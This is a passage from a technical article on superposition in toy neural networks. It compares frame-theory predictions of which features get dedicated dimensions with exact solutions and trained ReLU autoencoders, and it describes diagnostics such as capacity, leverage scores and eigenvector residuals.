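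V ≥ (k − 1)(n − 1) / [(k − 3)(d − 1) + 2(n − 1)].

For large k the right-hand side approaches (n − 1)/(d − 1). The fundamental frame inequality gives the same number. With squared norms V, 1, …, 1, it requires V ≤ (V + n − 1)/d, which rearranges to V ≤ (n − 1)/(d − 1).

A similar calculation shows that the network ignores the feature when V is at most 2(n − 1)/[(k − 3)d + 2(n − 1)], which approaches zero for large k. For six features in three dimensions, the two thresholds are:

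| Kurtosis k | Probability present, if values are uniform | Ignored up to V = | Dedicated from V = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 1.875 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.03 | 2.43 |
| infinite | approaching 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

At k = 3 the two thresholds coincide, so the feature jumps from being ignored to having its own dimension as V passes 1. At higher kurtosis the thresholds differ, and the feature's capacity rises continuously between them. Scherlis and colleagues compare this to a phase transition in physics, where a line of abrupt changes ends at a critical point, beyond which the change is smooth.

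The frame rule is already close at k = 100, but at k = 10 it makes some wrong predictions. For example, when V = 2 it predicts a capacity of 2/(7/3) ≈ 0.86 for the first feature, but the best network gives that feature a whole dimension.

### Importances 9, 3, 2, 2 and 2

The earlier example with squared norms 9, 3, 2, 2 and 2 in three dimensions had one dedicated vector and a frame bound of 4.5 for the other four. Here we use the same five numbers as importances instead of squared norms.

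At k = 10, suppose that only the first feature is dedicated. The other four importances add up to 9, and these features must share two dimensions, so

(9 × 9/λ − 4 × 2)/7 = 2.

This gives λ = 81/22 ≈ 3.68. The second feature's importance, 3, is below λ, so the assumption was right. The second feature has capacity 0.762 and a squared norm of about 2.81, and the last three features each have capacity 0.413 and a squared norm of about 1.52. These squared norms are somewhat below the features' importances of 3 and 2.

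At k = 4 the same assumption gives λ = 2.7, which is below 3. The second feature must therefore have its own dimension too, which leaves one dimension for the last three features, each with a capacity of 1/3. Then λ is 18/7 ≈ 2.57.

| Kurtosis k | λ | Capacity of the 9 | Capacity of the 3 | Capacity of each 2 | Loss | Loss with only three features represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.57 | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 20.6 | 24 |
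| 10 | 3.68 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.413 | 31.2 | 72 |
| 100 | 4.41 | 1 | 0.674 | 0.442 | 38.2 | 792 |
| infinite | 4.5 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 39 | infinite |

The second feature loses its own dimension when k rises above 5. If values are uniform when present, this happens when features are present in less than 36% of inputs.

The last column assumes that the network gives each of the three most important features its own dimension and ignores two features of importance 2. The loss from ignoring features grows in proportion to k − 1. By contrast, a network that sets each feature's squared norm equal to its importance and minimizes the frame potential has a loss of 39 at any kurtosis. At k = 10, shortening the vectors of the features that share dimensions reduces this loss to 31.2.

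### Long lists of importances

How large the kurtosis must be for the frame rule to work depends on how widely the importances vary. Take 1,000 features in 100 dimensions with importances 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/1000. Solving for λ gives:

| Kurtosis k | Dedicated | Sharing | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | 182 | 767 |
| 100 | 25 | 975 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 979 | 0 |
| infinite | 20 | 980 | 0 |

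At k = 10, the frame rule finds fewer than half of the dedicated features. The network ignores most of the features on the list, but the rule can't predict that any will be ignored, because it takes every norm as given and none of the importances is zero. For features with a kurtosis of 100, it misses only five of the 25 dedicated ones.

Anyone who knows the importances and k can avoid these errors by using the exact formula. The frame rule is simpler, but in this model it is mainly useful for explaining the formula's behaviour for sparse features.

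### Why nothing needs to be shared at a kurtosis of 3 or less

With the best norm for each capacity, a feature's contribution to the loss is

2(k − 1)(1 − C_i)v_i² / [(k − 3)C_i + 2].

At k = 3 this is 2(1 − C_i)v_i², which falls linearly as the capacity increases. Extra capacity is then most useful when it goes to the most important feature that has less than a full dimension. So the d most important features get a dimension each, and the network ignores the rest. Ties are the exception. If all features are equally important, any division of capacity that uses all the dimensions is equally good.

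Below 3, the more capacity a feature has, the more it benefits from further capacity. If two features of equal importance each have half a dimension, giving the whole dimension to one of them lowers the loss. The best network again represents d features with a dimension each, but now even when there are ties.

For normally distributed features, which have k = 3, there is also a theorem about training. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues studied the same network in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (2019), with normally distributed inputs and a target that can be any quadratic function without negative eigenvalues. The smallest possible loss is twice the sum of the squared eigenvalues beyond the d largest. For the target y, the eigenvalues are the importances, so this is the loss from representing the d most important features and ignoring the others.

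They proved that stochastic gradient descent reaches this minimum from a random start if it sees a new example at every step, takes very small steps and runs long enough. In simulations with 450 inputs and randomly chosen importances, the trained networks' losses closely matched the theory.

For sparser features, the evidence is experimental. Scherlis and colleagues trained their network at different levels of importance and sparsity, and the capacities agreed with their predictions. Shi and colleagues caution that the formula describes the optimum, which training may not reach. They also warn against applying the threshold of 3 to other models without checking which moment matters, whether the features have mean zero and what the training objective is.

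### Features with different sparsities

Scherlis and colleagues give all features the same kurtosis. Their paper doesn't cover unequal kurtosis, but the derivation above extends to it easily. If feature i has kurtosis k_i, the first part of the loss becomes the sum of (k_i − 1)(a_i − v_i)², and the overlap part doesn't change. The benefit of extra capacity is still 2(a_i/C_i)². So if every k_i is above 3, all sharing features again have the same ratio λ, and

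C_i = [(k_i − 1)v_i/λ − 2] / (k_i − 3),

with the same limits of 0 and 1. The sharing features still have squared norms λC_i, so the existence argument doesn't change either.

A feature gets a dedicated dimension when v_i ≥ λ, whatever its own kurtosis. At full capacity its best squared norm is v_i, so the benefit of the last bit of capacity is 2v_i², which doesn't depend on k_i. Its kurtosis matters only indirectly. When the feature shares dimensions, a higher k_i increases its capacity at a given λ, which raises λ for every feature. A feature is ignored when v_i ≤ 2λ/(k_i − 1), so this threshold does depend on its own kurtosis.

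Sparsity doesn't count against a feature here because every feature is assumed to have variance 1, so a rare feature must take larger values when it is present. Real features need not do this. If feature i has variance σ_i² and coefficient c_i in the target, dividing its values by σ_i turns the coefficient into v_i = c_iσ_i², which is the importance to use in all the formulas. If all features have the same variance, this adjustment doesn't change the capacities. It only multiplies the loss by a constant, as the general formula of Gamarnik and colleagues shows.

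Now suppose that a feature is present with probability p_i, and that its values when present have mean 0, mean square m and kurtosis κ. Its variance is p_im and its overall kurtosis is κ/p_i. The two conditions become

- dedicated if c_ip_im ≥ λ,
- ignored if c_im(κ − p_i) ≤ 2λ.

A feature that is half as frequent needs twice the coefficient to get its own dimension. But if the feature is rare, its frequency hardly affects whether the network represents it at all, because p_i is small compared with κ. The network gives such a feature a small capacity, roughly in proportion to p_i.

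For example, suppose four features in two dimensions have coefficients of 1, and their values when present are uniform with mean square 1. Three of them are each present in 10% of inputs, so each has v_i = 0.1 and k_i = 18. When the fourth has its own dimension, these three have capacity 1/3 each, which gives λ = (17 × 0.1)/(15/3 + 2) ≈ 0.243. The fourth feature therefore gets its own dimension if it is present in at least about 24% of inputs. Applying the frame rule to the adjusted importances would put the threshold at 30%.

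The adjustment also matters when comparing the prediction with a trained network. A network trained on the original values learns the vectors w_i/σ_i instead of the w_i in the formulas, so we have to multiply each trained vector by σ_i before computing its norm and capacity. This rescaling doesn't change which vectors are at right angles, so the same features are dedicated with or without it, but vectors that share dimensions may form a tight frame only after rescaling.

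## Comparing the prediction with ReLU autoencoders of unequal importance

In the quadratic model, a feature's importance is a coefficient in the sum that the network has to compute. The autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues has to reconstruct its n inputs instead. Its output is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

and its loss is the average of

I_1(x_1 − x′_1)² + … + I_n(x_n − x′_n)².

Each value x_i is 0 with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The density p = 1 − S is the probability that a feature is present, and it is the same for all features here. The importance I_i is now a weight on an error rather than a coefficient.

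We can try the frame rule here too, again using importances in place of squared norms. If one feature has importance V and the other n − 1 features have importance 1, the rule predicts that the first feature gets its own dimension once V reaches (n − 1)/(d − 1).

### Without the ReLU

Drop the ReLU and centre the inputs, so that each feature has mean 0 and variance σ². (In the linear network, the best offset b does the centring anyway.) The expected loss is then σ² times

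the sum of I_i(1 − a_i)² over all features + the sum of I_j(w_i·w_j)² over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j.

Elhage and colleagues call the first part "feature benefit" and the second "interference".

A short argument finds the minimum for any positive importances. Let e_i be the list of n numbers with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. Let P be the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the rows of W, which has at most d dimensions. Feature i contributes I_i times the squared distance between e_i and column i of WᵀW. That column lies in the row space of W, so the squared distance is at least 1 − P_ii, the squared distance from e_i to the space itself. The loss is therefore at least

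σ²[I_1(1 − P_11) + … + I_n(1 − P_nn)],

with equality exactly when WᵀW = P. If P has rank d, the vectors then form a tight frame with A = 1, and P_ii is both the squared norm and the capacity of feature i.

With equal importances, the bound is the same for every list of capacities that adds up to d. Every tight frame with A = 1 attains it, so all of these lists are optimal. With unequal importances, each unit of capacity given to feature i lowers the bound by σ²I_i. The best network therefore gives one dimension to each of the d most important features and none to the rest.

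The fundamental frame inequality does not determine which features a linear network learns. Three features in two dimensions with importances of 1.02, 1.01 and 1 satisfy it easily, and the frame rule predicts capacities of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.66, but the linear network's capacities are 1, 1 and 0. When Elhage and colleagues trained a linear network on 20 features in five dimensions, with importances 0.7, 0.7², 0.7³ and so on, it always learned the five most important features.

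The linear network also shortens the vectors of features that share dimensions. Three unit vectors 120 degrees apart, with equal importances of 1, give a loss of 1.5σ². Shrinking their squared norms to 2/3 reduces the loss to σ², the minimum. The ReLU removes most of this pressure to shrink.

### Two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two features and one dimension to see when a feature gets its own dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's from 0.1 to 10. They also varied the density of both features from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

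"Toy Models of Superposition" compares the results with three candidate solutions: keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or store them as an opposite pair, W = (1, −1). A network that ignores a feature does best to output its mean, p/2, which leaves an expected squared error equal to the variance, p/3 − p²/4. An opposite pair with zero offsets makes errors only when both features are present. Each error then equals the smaller of the two values, which has a mean square of 1/6 when both values are uniform. If the second feature has importance V, the pair's loss is therefore (1 + V)p²/6.

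The pair has the lowest loss of the three when V lies between 2p/(4 − 5p) and (4 − 5p)/(2p):

| Density p | Second feature ignored below V = | Second feature dedicated above V = |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 17.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 197.5 |

The two boundaries meet at p = 4/7. Above that density, the more important feature gets the dimension and the network does not represent the other. Elhage and colleagues found abrupt changes between the three outcomes in both the calculation and the trained networks.

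In one dimension, the largest importance can't exceed the sum of all of them, so the frame rule has no threshold and predicts that features share the dimension at every V. This prediction is right for a wide range of importances if features are sparse, but the predicted capacities are wrong. At V = 10, the predicted capacity of the second feature is 10/11, while each feature in the opposite pair has a capacity of 1/2.

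The three candidates are not the only solutions. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath solved the expected loss exactly for the network without offsets. In part of the diagram, the best weights change smoothly with density, which explains a blurry region in the trained results. He also found a "confused feature" solution at high density, in which both weights are close to 1/√2. This solution makes sense when the inputs are not centred. If both features are always present, their values have a mean square of 1/3 and a mean product of 1/4, so the direction (1, 1)/√2 carries the most signal. An offset that accounts for the means removes this advantage.

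### Three features in two dimensions

For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues fixed two importances at 1 and varied the third. They considered four candidates, whose losses follow from the same two numbers:

| Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|
| Third feature ignored | V(p/3 − p²/4) |
| One of the other two ignored | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Third feature opposite one of the others | (1 + V)p²/6 |
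| Third feature alone, the others opposite each other | p²/3 |

Among these candidates, the third feature gets its own dimension as soon as V exceeds 1. The other two then form an opposite pair at densities below 4/7, and above 4/7 the network drops one of them. The frame rule puts the threshold at V = 2. It predicts that a feature with importance 1.5 shares a dimension, with capacity 1.5/1.75 ≈ 0.86, but the best candidate gives that feature a whole dimension.

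Elhage and colleagues left the triangle out of this comparison. When three features are equally important, frame theory predicts that their unit vectors form a triangle. The triangle and the single vector with an opposite pair both reconstruct inputs with one active feature perfectly, so when features are sparse, which arrangement has the lower loss depends on inputs with two active features.

Suppose two active features have values x and y, and their vectors have an overlap of −c. The network subtracts cy from its reading of x, and the ReLU stops the result at zero. The error in x is therefore the smaller of x and cy, with a mean square of c²/3 − c³/6. In the triangle c is 1/2, so each error has a mean square of 1/16. With three pairs of features and two errors per pair, the loss is about 3p²/8. The other arrangement, in which one feature gets its own dimension and the other two share the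 second, has a lower loss of p²/3. It is therefore better for three equal, sparse features with uniform values, although Elhage and colleagues suggest that an equilateral triangle is the best strategy for three equal features.

So a feature can get its own dimension even when all importances are equal and satisfy the fundamental frame inequality by a clear margin. The inequality guarantees that a tight frame exists, but not that it has the lowest loss.

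The outcome changes again if every feature is exactly 1 when present. With unit-length vectors and zero offsets, the error is then c, and the loss for sparse features is p² times the total squared overlap. This favours the triangle, which has a total squared overlap of 3/2, compared with 2 for the other arrangement.

For unequal importances, start with the third feature alone on its axis and tilt each of the other two away from it by an angle φ. With s = sin²φ, the loss is

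p²[2 + (2V − 6)s + 8s²].

If V is below 3, some tilt lowers the loss, so all three features share dimensions. At V = 1, the best tilt is 30 degrees, which gives the triangle. When V is 3 or more, the third feature gets its own dimension.

For the same three importances, the threshold is therefore 1 with uniform values, 3 with values of 0 or 1, and 2 under the frame rule. The frame rule gives one answer because it doesn't depend on the distribution of the values. Shi and colleagues warn that the boundaries in these phase diagrams depend on the feature distribution, the activation function and the objective, and here changing the distribution alone shifts the boundary by a factor of three.

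### Six features in three and in five dimensions

Scherlis and colleagues trained the autoencoder alongside their own model, with six features: five of equal importance and one whose importance varied. They tried both three and five dimensions, with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU (smoothed ReLU) activations. The frame threshold for the feature of varying importance is V = 2.5 in three dimensions and V = 1.25 in five.

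With six features in three dimensions, the threshold fails badly. A feature stayed in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. Over a large region of the diagram, the odd feature's capacity stayed close to 1/2, whereas in the quadratic model it rises steadily from 0 to 1. With six features in five dimensions, superposition no longer persisted at such extreme differences in importance.

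Scherlis and colleagues attribute the value of 1/2 to opposite pairs. To see why pairs are so hard to break up in three dimensions, consider the loss on inputs with one active feature. If feature i has value x, this loss is

I_i[x − ReLU(a_ix + b_i)]² + the sum of I_j·ReLU((w_i·w_j)x + b_j)² over all other features j.

The first term is zero for every x between 0 and 1 only if a_i = 1 and b_i = 0. With zero offsets, the second term is zero only if no overlap is positive. When features are very sparse, most nonzero inputs have one active feature, so a network that can make this loss zero has a large advantage.

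At most 2d nonzero vectors in d dimensions can have no positive overlaps with one another. To prove this, pick one vector and project the others onto the space perpendicular to it. If two vectors have overlaps −s and −t with a unit vector in the chosen direction, the projection lowers their mutual overlap by st, so it is still not positive. At most one vector projects to zero, because such a vector must point exactly opposite to the chosen one, and two of them would overlap positively. Each step therefore removes one dimension and at most two vectors. After d − 1 steps, one dimension is left, which can hold at most two vectors, one in each direction, so there were at most 2d at the start.

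If there are exactly 2d vectors, each step must remove two. Each vector then has one other pointing in the opposite direction, and the rest are perpendicular to both.

Six features in three dimensions are at this limit. The only way to make the loss on single features zero is to form three perpendicular pairs, in which every feature has capacity 1/2. This is true for any importances, because weighting an error of zero has no effect.

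An important feature can escape only at the expense of the others. Suppose it takes its own dimension, four of the others form two pairs, and the network ignores the fifth. This arrangement has a lower loss than three pairs only if

V > (4 − 5p)/(2p),

the same boundary as for two features in one dimension. It is 17.5 at a density of 0.1 and 197.5 at 0.01. The network could instead squeeze all five other features into the remaining plane, which lowers the threshold. But at most four vectors in a plane can avoid positive overlaps, so this still adds a loss proportional to p. Forming a pair costs the important feature only an amount proportional to Vp². The threshold therefore grows roughly like 1/p as features become sparser, while the quadratic model's threshold settles at 2.5.

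Six features in five dimensions are far below the limit of ten. Four features can have their own dimensions while the other two, i and j, share the fifth as a pair, with a loss of (I_i + I_j)p²/6. The two least important features should form the pair, so with uniform values the odd feature gets its own dimension once V exceeds 1. The frame rule's threshold of 1.25 for five dimensions is slightly too high, and its threshold of 2.5 for three dimensions is far too low.

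The limit also explains an experiment by Elhage and colleagues with five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When all features were always present, the two most important each had their own dimension. At 80% sparsity, the four most important formed two pairs of opposite vectors, and the network did not represent the fifth. At 90% sparsity, all five formed a pentagon, and some overlaps became positive. The capacity of each represented feature fell from 1 with two features to 1/2 with four and about 2/5 with five, although the importances stayed the same.

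### Importance doesn't set the length

In the quadratic model, an important feature has a long vector because its coefficient is large. In the autoencoder, the ideal squared norm is 1 for every feature that the network represents, since the correct output is x_i itself. Raising a feature's importance increases the loss from a given deviation from 1 but doesn't change the ideal value.

This conflicts with the single large block that the frame rule would produce. For six features in three dimensions with V = 2, the rule gives capacities of 6/7 for the odd feature and 3/7 for each of the others. In a tight frame, capacities are proportional to squared norms, so the odd feature's squared norm would have to be twice that of each other feature. If all squared norms are 1, a tight frame gives every feature the same capacity.

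According to Scherlis and colleagues, the autoencoder prefers small blocks because separate blocks can have different frame bounds, so the lengths within one don't restrict the lengths within another. In a tight block of m unit vectors in k dimensions, each vector has a capacity of k/m. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions and found that capacities clustered at 3/4 (a tetrahedron), 2/3 (a triangle), 1/2 (an opposite pair), 2/5 (a pentagon) and 3/8 (a square antiprism). They also report that as importances become unequal, these shapes first deform smoothly and then change abruptly into different ones.

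The squared norms are not always exactly 1. In a pentagon, neighbouring vectors overlap positively, and slightly negative offsets cut off the resulting noise. The vectors become a little longer to compensate. This increase depends on the amount of positive overlap, so it doesn't restore the proportionality between importance and squared norm that the frame rule requires.

The lengths also split into two groups in autoencoders with many features. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the autoencoder on 10,000 equally important, equally frequent features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, some features had vectors with norms of order 1 and the rest had norms near zero, even though nothing in the data distinguished them. The frame rule would have given all 10,000 features the same capacity. The networks always represented more features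 than they had dimensions.

Guo and colleagues explain the split by comparing the loss from ignoring a feature with the loss from representing it. The first doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but the second falls as dimensions are added, because the overlaps become smaller. When interference is too strong, representing some features properly and leaving out the others gives a lower loss than representing them all. The width at which every feature gets a vector grows roughly like E·ln(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. Frame theory has no counterpart to this threshold.

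An experiment in *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition* shows that a network's representation depends on each feature's average importance. A random label determined which half of the 20 features was important on each input, while the feature values stayed independent. The networks had ten dimensions and represented about 16 to 18 features, much as they did with fixed importances. Never being important together did not lead features to share dimensions, because a feature that doesn't matter on a given input still interferes with one that does. Since the label was independent of the feature values, averaging over it replaces each importance with its mean.

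### Weights that belong to pairs

Even if all norms are held at 1, the importances weight the interference in a way that generally doesn't match the frame potential. An overlap between features i and j causes an error in both, so the squared overlap is weighted by I_i + I_j. This weighting is exact in the linear network, and it also holds for sparse 0-or-1 features whose overlaps are all negative or zero.

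To turn the weighted sum into a frame potential, we would multiply the squared norm of each vector by some number m_i. This multiplies the squared overlap of features i and j by m_im_j, so we would need

I_i + I_j = m_im_j for every pair.

For any four features, this requires (I_1 + I_2)(I_3 + I_4) to equal (I_1 + I_3)(I_2 + I_4), which holds only if I_1 = I_4 or I_2 = I_3. Importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give products of 21 and 24, so no rescaling works. The condition must hold for every ordering of the four features, so at least three of the importances must be equal. In a longer list, all but one must be equal.

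The exception covers the experiments with a single odd feature. If one importance is V and the others are 1, we can take m = √2 for the equal features and m = (V + 1)/√2 for the odd one. Applying the fundamental frame inequality to these numbers instead of the importances gives a dedicated dimension when

V ≥ 2(n − 1)/(d − 1) − 1.

For three features in two dimensions, the predicted threshold is 3, which matches the direct calculation for 0-or-1 values. Frame theory therefore predicts a threshold correctly in one ReLU case, but only after the weights are derived from the loss.

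With six features in three dimensions, the same formula gives 4, but it doesn't apply to the ReLU network. Six vectors in three dimensions can avoid positive overlaps only if they form opposite pairs, so any other tight frame has positive overlaps, which cause errors even when only one feature is active. No choice of m_i can account for this, because the frame potential ignores the signs of overlaps.

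### Longer lists of importances

Researchers have also trained autoencoders in which every feature has a different importance. We can run the splitting procedure on their importances and compare the result with the trained networks:

| Features and dimensions | Importances | Frame rule | Trained ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in 5 | 0.7^i | 2 dedicated, 18 sharing | No dedicated features at high sparsity |
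| 20 in 6 | 0.7^i | 3 dedicated, 17 sharing | 10 represented at density 0.1 |
| 32 in 8 | 0.9^i | None dedicated, 32 sharing | 22 represented at density 0.05 |

The first row comes from Elhage and colleagues. As they made the features sparser, superposition began among the less important ones, mostly as opposite pairs, and gradually reached the most important. The frame rule correctly predicts that important features enter superposition last, but it also predicts that the top two never share a dimension. A larger version with 80 features in 20 dimensions and importances 0.9^i gave similar results. For that model, the rule predicts that 11 features each get their own dimension.

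The second network is from *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025). It represented 10 of its 20 features, fewer than the 12 it could have represented in opposite pairs.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports the third. The network dropped the ten least important features, whose vectors shrank almost to zero, and represented the other 22 well. In the frame rule's solution, all 32 features share the eight dimensions, with capacities from 0.83 down to 0.03. The quadratic model's exact formula can predict that some features are ignored. If we used the importances as coefficients and a kurtosis of about 34, the value for these inputs after centring, it would predict five ignored features, half as many as training dropped.

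Chaudhari and colleagues also repeated the phase-diagram experiments with two features in one dimension, three in one and three in two. They varied the last feature's importance from 0.1 to 3 and kept the best of ten networks at each point. In all three setups, the ordinary networks showed clear jumps between ignoring the last feature, having it share a dimension and giving it its own.

The jumps largely disappeared in mixture-of-experts networks, in which a learned router sends each input to one of several smaller networks called experts. In set-ups with two experts, some experts resembled the ordinary network but changed more gradually, and one expert in each set-up specialised in the most important feature. An overlap between two vectors in one expert causes no error on inputs that the router sends to another expert. A prediction based on a single list of importances and a single number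 of dimensions does not account for this routing.

A rule that found the arrangement with the lowest loss could still mispredict a trained autoencoder. For the frame potential with fixed norms, every local minimum is global, but McGrath's exact calculation shows that the ReLU network can have two distinct minima even with two features and one dimension, not counting the mirror image of each. Near a transition, far fewer starting points can lead to the better minimum than to the worse one, so networks trained on the same importances may give the same feature different capacities.

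## Checking trained weights for dedicated and shared dimensions

After training, nobody has to predict the geometry, because W contains all the norms and angles. A short calculation shows which features have a dimension to themselves:

1. Compute the squared norms a_i and set aside the features whose vectors are close to zero, since the network ignores them.
2. Compute the capacities C_i and add them up. The total is at most the rank of W, which is the number of dimensions that the vectors span.
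3. Compute the leverage scores ℓ_i = w_iᵀF⁺w_i. The pseudoinverse F⁺ inverts F on the space that the vectors span and sends everything perpendicular to that space to zero. If W has rank d, F⁺ is the ordinary inverse.
4. Compute how far each vector is from being an eigenvector of F. With κ_i = a_i/C_i, the relative residual is ‖Fw_i − κ_iw_i‖ / (κ_i‖w_i‖).
5. Use the Gram matrix to find out which features overlap with which.

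As before, κ_i is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of F. Ivanov and colleagues show that the relative residual is their standard deviation under the same weights, divided by κ_i. The residual is zero exactly when w_i is an eigenvector of F.

### Leverage and the best linear reading

Each feature's leverage score is the upper limit on its capacity used in the proof that capacities add up to at most d. The leverage scores always add up to the rank of W, so we can't use their total to tell how the features are arranged. Comparing each feature's leverage score with its capacity is more useful.

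Suppose the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Scherlis and colleagues show that C_i is then the squared correlation between x_i and the reading w_i·h, which is the fraction of the variance of x_i that this reading explains. They also propose the leverage score as an alternative definition of capacity. They suspected, without working it out, that it is the fraction explained by the best linear reading of x_i. This is correct, because the covariance matrix of h is F and the covariance of h with x_i is w_i, so the standard regression formula gives the leverage score w_iᵀF⁺w_i as the largest fraction of variance that any linear reading can explain.

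This explains why a capacity can't exceed the corresponding leverage score. The difference between them is the loss from reading a feature along its own vector instead of along the best direction.

A feature can have a leverage score near 1 without having its own dimension. Take the vectors (1, δ) and (1, −δ), where δ is small but not zero. They point in almost the same direction and each has a capacity of about 1/2, but both leverage scores are exactly 1, because a linear readout can separate the features by greatly magnifying the second coordinate. This would also magnify any noise. If δ is zero, both scores drop to 1/2. Scherlis and colleagues note this jump as a drawback of the alternative definition.

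Both measures apply only to linear decoding. Shi and colleagues point out that when two sparse features share one dimension, every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a ReLU decoder can recover nearly all of it. A capacity of 1/2 therefore doesn't mean that the network has lost half the information.

### When the capacities use every dimension

A network is saturated if its capacities add up to the rank of W. This happens only if the features split into orthogonal blocks, each of which is a tight frame for the subspace it spans.

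In their proof, Ivanov and colleagues examine when the Cauchy–Schwarz bound C_i ≤ ℓ_i becomes an equality. This requires F^(1/2)w_i = cF^(−1/2)w_i for some number c, with powers of F⁺ in place of negative powers if F has no inverse. Multiplying by F^(1/2) gives Fw_i = cw_i. In a saturated network, every capacity must equal its leverage score, so every w_i is an eigenvector of F. Grouping the vectors by eigenvalue then produces orthogonal tight frames, as it does for the local minimizers of the frame potential.

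Scherlis and colleagues had already proved the result using the Gram matrix G = WᵀW. As in the argument for the linear autoencoder, e_i has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, and P is the projection onto the row space of W. By definition, C_i is the squared cosine of the angle between e_i and column i of G. That column lies in the row space, where no vector makes a smaller angle with e_i than Pe_i does. The squared cosine of the angle between Pe_i and e_i is P_ii, so C_i is at most P_ii. The P_ii add up to the rank of W, so the C_i add up to at most that rank.

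If the total reaches the rank, each column of G must be a multiple of the matching column of P, so G_ij = μ_iP_ij for some positive numbers μ_i. (This excludes features with zero vectors.) Both G and P are symmetric, so μ_iP_ij = μ_jP_ij. If μ_i and μ_j differ, P_ij must be zero, and the two features' vectors are orthogonal. Features with the same μ have a Gram matrix equal to μ times a projection, so they form a tight frame with frame bound μ.

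The converse follows from the rule for a single tight frame. In a tight block with frame bound λ, each capacity is a_i/λ, and the capacities add up to the block's dimension. Summing the capacities over all blocks therefore gives the rank.

Scherlis and colleagues call such a combination of blocks a tegum product, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same term when they describe the result using frame theory. The extreme cases are a single tight frame and a set of perpendicular vectors, each with its own dimension. Saturation is compatible with both extremes and everything in between, so it doesn't determine how many features have dedicated dimensions.

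### A triangle and an opposite pair in disguise

The "rock, paper, scissors, heads, tails" example of Ivanov and colleagues is easy to read when the triangle lies in a coordinate plane and the pair on the remaining axis. Rotating the space and shuffling the features hides both:

w_1 = (2, −1, −1)/√6, w_2 = (1, 1, 1)/√3, w_3 = (−1, 2, −1)/√6, w_4 = (−1, −1, −1)/√3, w_5 = (−1, −1, 2)/√6.

All five vectors have length 1. The frame operator has 5/3 in every diagonal entry and 1/6 everywhere else. A tight frame of five unit vectors in three dimensions has the same diagonal, so anyone who looked only at the diagonal would miss the blocks.

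Multiplying F by the vectors reveals the structure. For the odd-numbered vectors the result is 3/2 times the vector, and for w_2 and w_4 it is 2 times the vector. All five are eigenvectors, so every residual is zero. The capacities are still 2/3 for three features and 1/2 for the other two, and each equals its leverage score. The Gram matrix shows who shares with whom:

| | w_1 | w_2 | w_3 | w_4 | w_5 |
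|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_1 | 1 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| w_2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| w_3 | −1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| w_4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| w_5 | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | 1 |

Features 1, 3 and 5 form the triangle, and features 2 and 4 form the pair.

Trained weights are never this exact. Suppose w_4 tilts by 10 degrees towards w_1:

| Feature | Capacity | Leverage | Relative residual |
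|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.654 | 0.660 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 9% |
| 3 and 5 | 0.663 each | 0.665 each | 6% |
| 4 | 0.496 | 0.497 | 4% |
| Total | 2.984 | 3 | |

The total capacity has fallen by only half a per cent, although the two blocks are no longer separate. The residuals change much more, because for a small tilt they grow in proportion to the tilt, while the loss of capacity grows with its square. A researcher checking whether the blocks are separate should therefore look at the residuals as well as the total.

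### The 3,200 trained networks

Ivanov and colleagues ran the largest test of saturation so far, training the ReLU autoencoder 3,200 times. Each network had 1,024 features, all equally important and, except in some additional runs, equally sparse. They did two runs for each combination of 32 widths, from 16 to 512 dimensions, and 50 sparsities, from 0 to 0.99.

The capacities added up to approximately the number of dimensions throughout, although Ivanov and colleagues show this only in a plot. The shortfall was larger at high sparsity. Since W kept its full rank, the shortfall must have come from vectors spread over eigenspaces with different eigenvalues. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that stronger interference forces features that are less sparse into tighter arrangements, and that a minority of features accounts for most of the spread at high sparsity.

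They also grouped more than three million features by eigenspace and checked whether capacity was proportional to squared norm within each group, with slope 1/λ. The fit was better where the features were more concentrated in single eigenspaces. This result is not fully independent of the first, because the equation C_i = a_i/κ_i holds for any weights, so a straight line shows only that κ_i is the same across the group.

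Ivanov and colleagues hypothesise that sufficiently symmetrical tight frames are stable, which could explain why training would lead to saturation. They show that if all features have the same sparsity, gradient descent can change the eigenvalues of such a frame but does not move features between eigenspaces. The frame is a fixed point in this respect, but that doesn't prove it is stable, since a saddle point is also a fixed point.

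### How much a nearly full budget shows

For networks that are only nearly saturated, Ivanov and colleagues give a bound. Let σ_i = 1 − C_i/ℓ_i be the fraction of its leverage that feature i fails to turn into capacity. The shortfall is then exactly

rank − (C_1 + … + C_n) = ℓ_1σ_1 + … + ℓ_nσ_n.

Suppose the total capacity is at least (1 − ε) times the rank. Each feature with σ_i ≥ τ adds at least τℓ_i to the gap between the rank and the total capacity, so together these features account for at most a fraction ε/τ of the total leverage.

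For example, in a network with 512 dimensions and 99% saturation, the features that lose at least a tenth of their leverage can together hold at most a tenth of the total, or about 51 dimensions. If each has a leverage of 1/2, there could be as many as 102 such features out of 1,024. The bound limits their combined leverage, but it doesn't identify them or rule them out.

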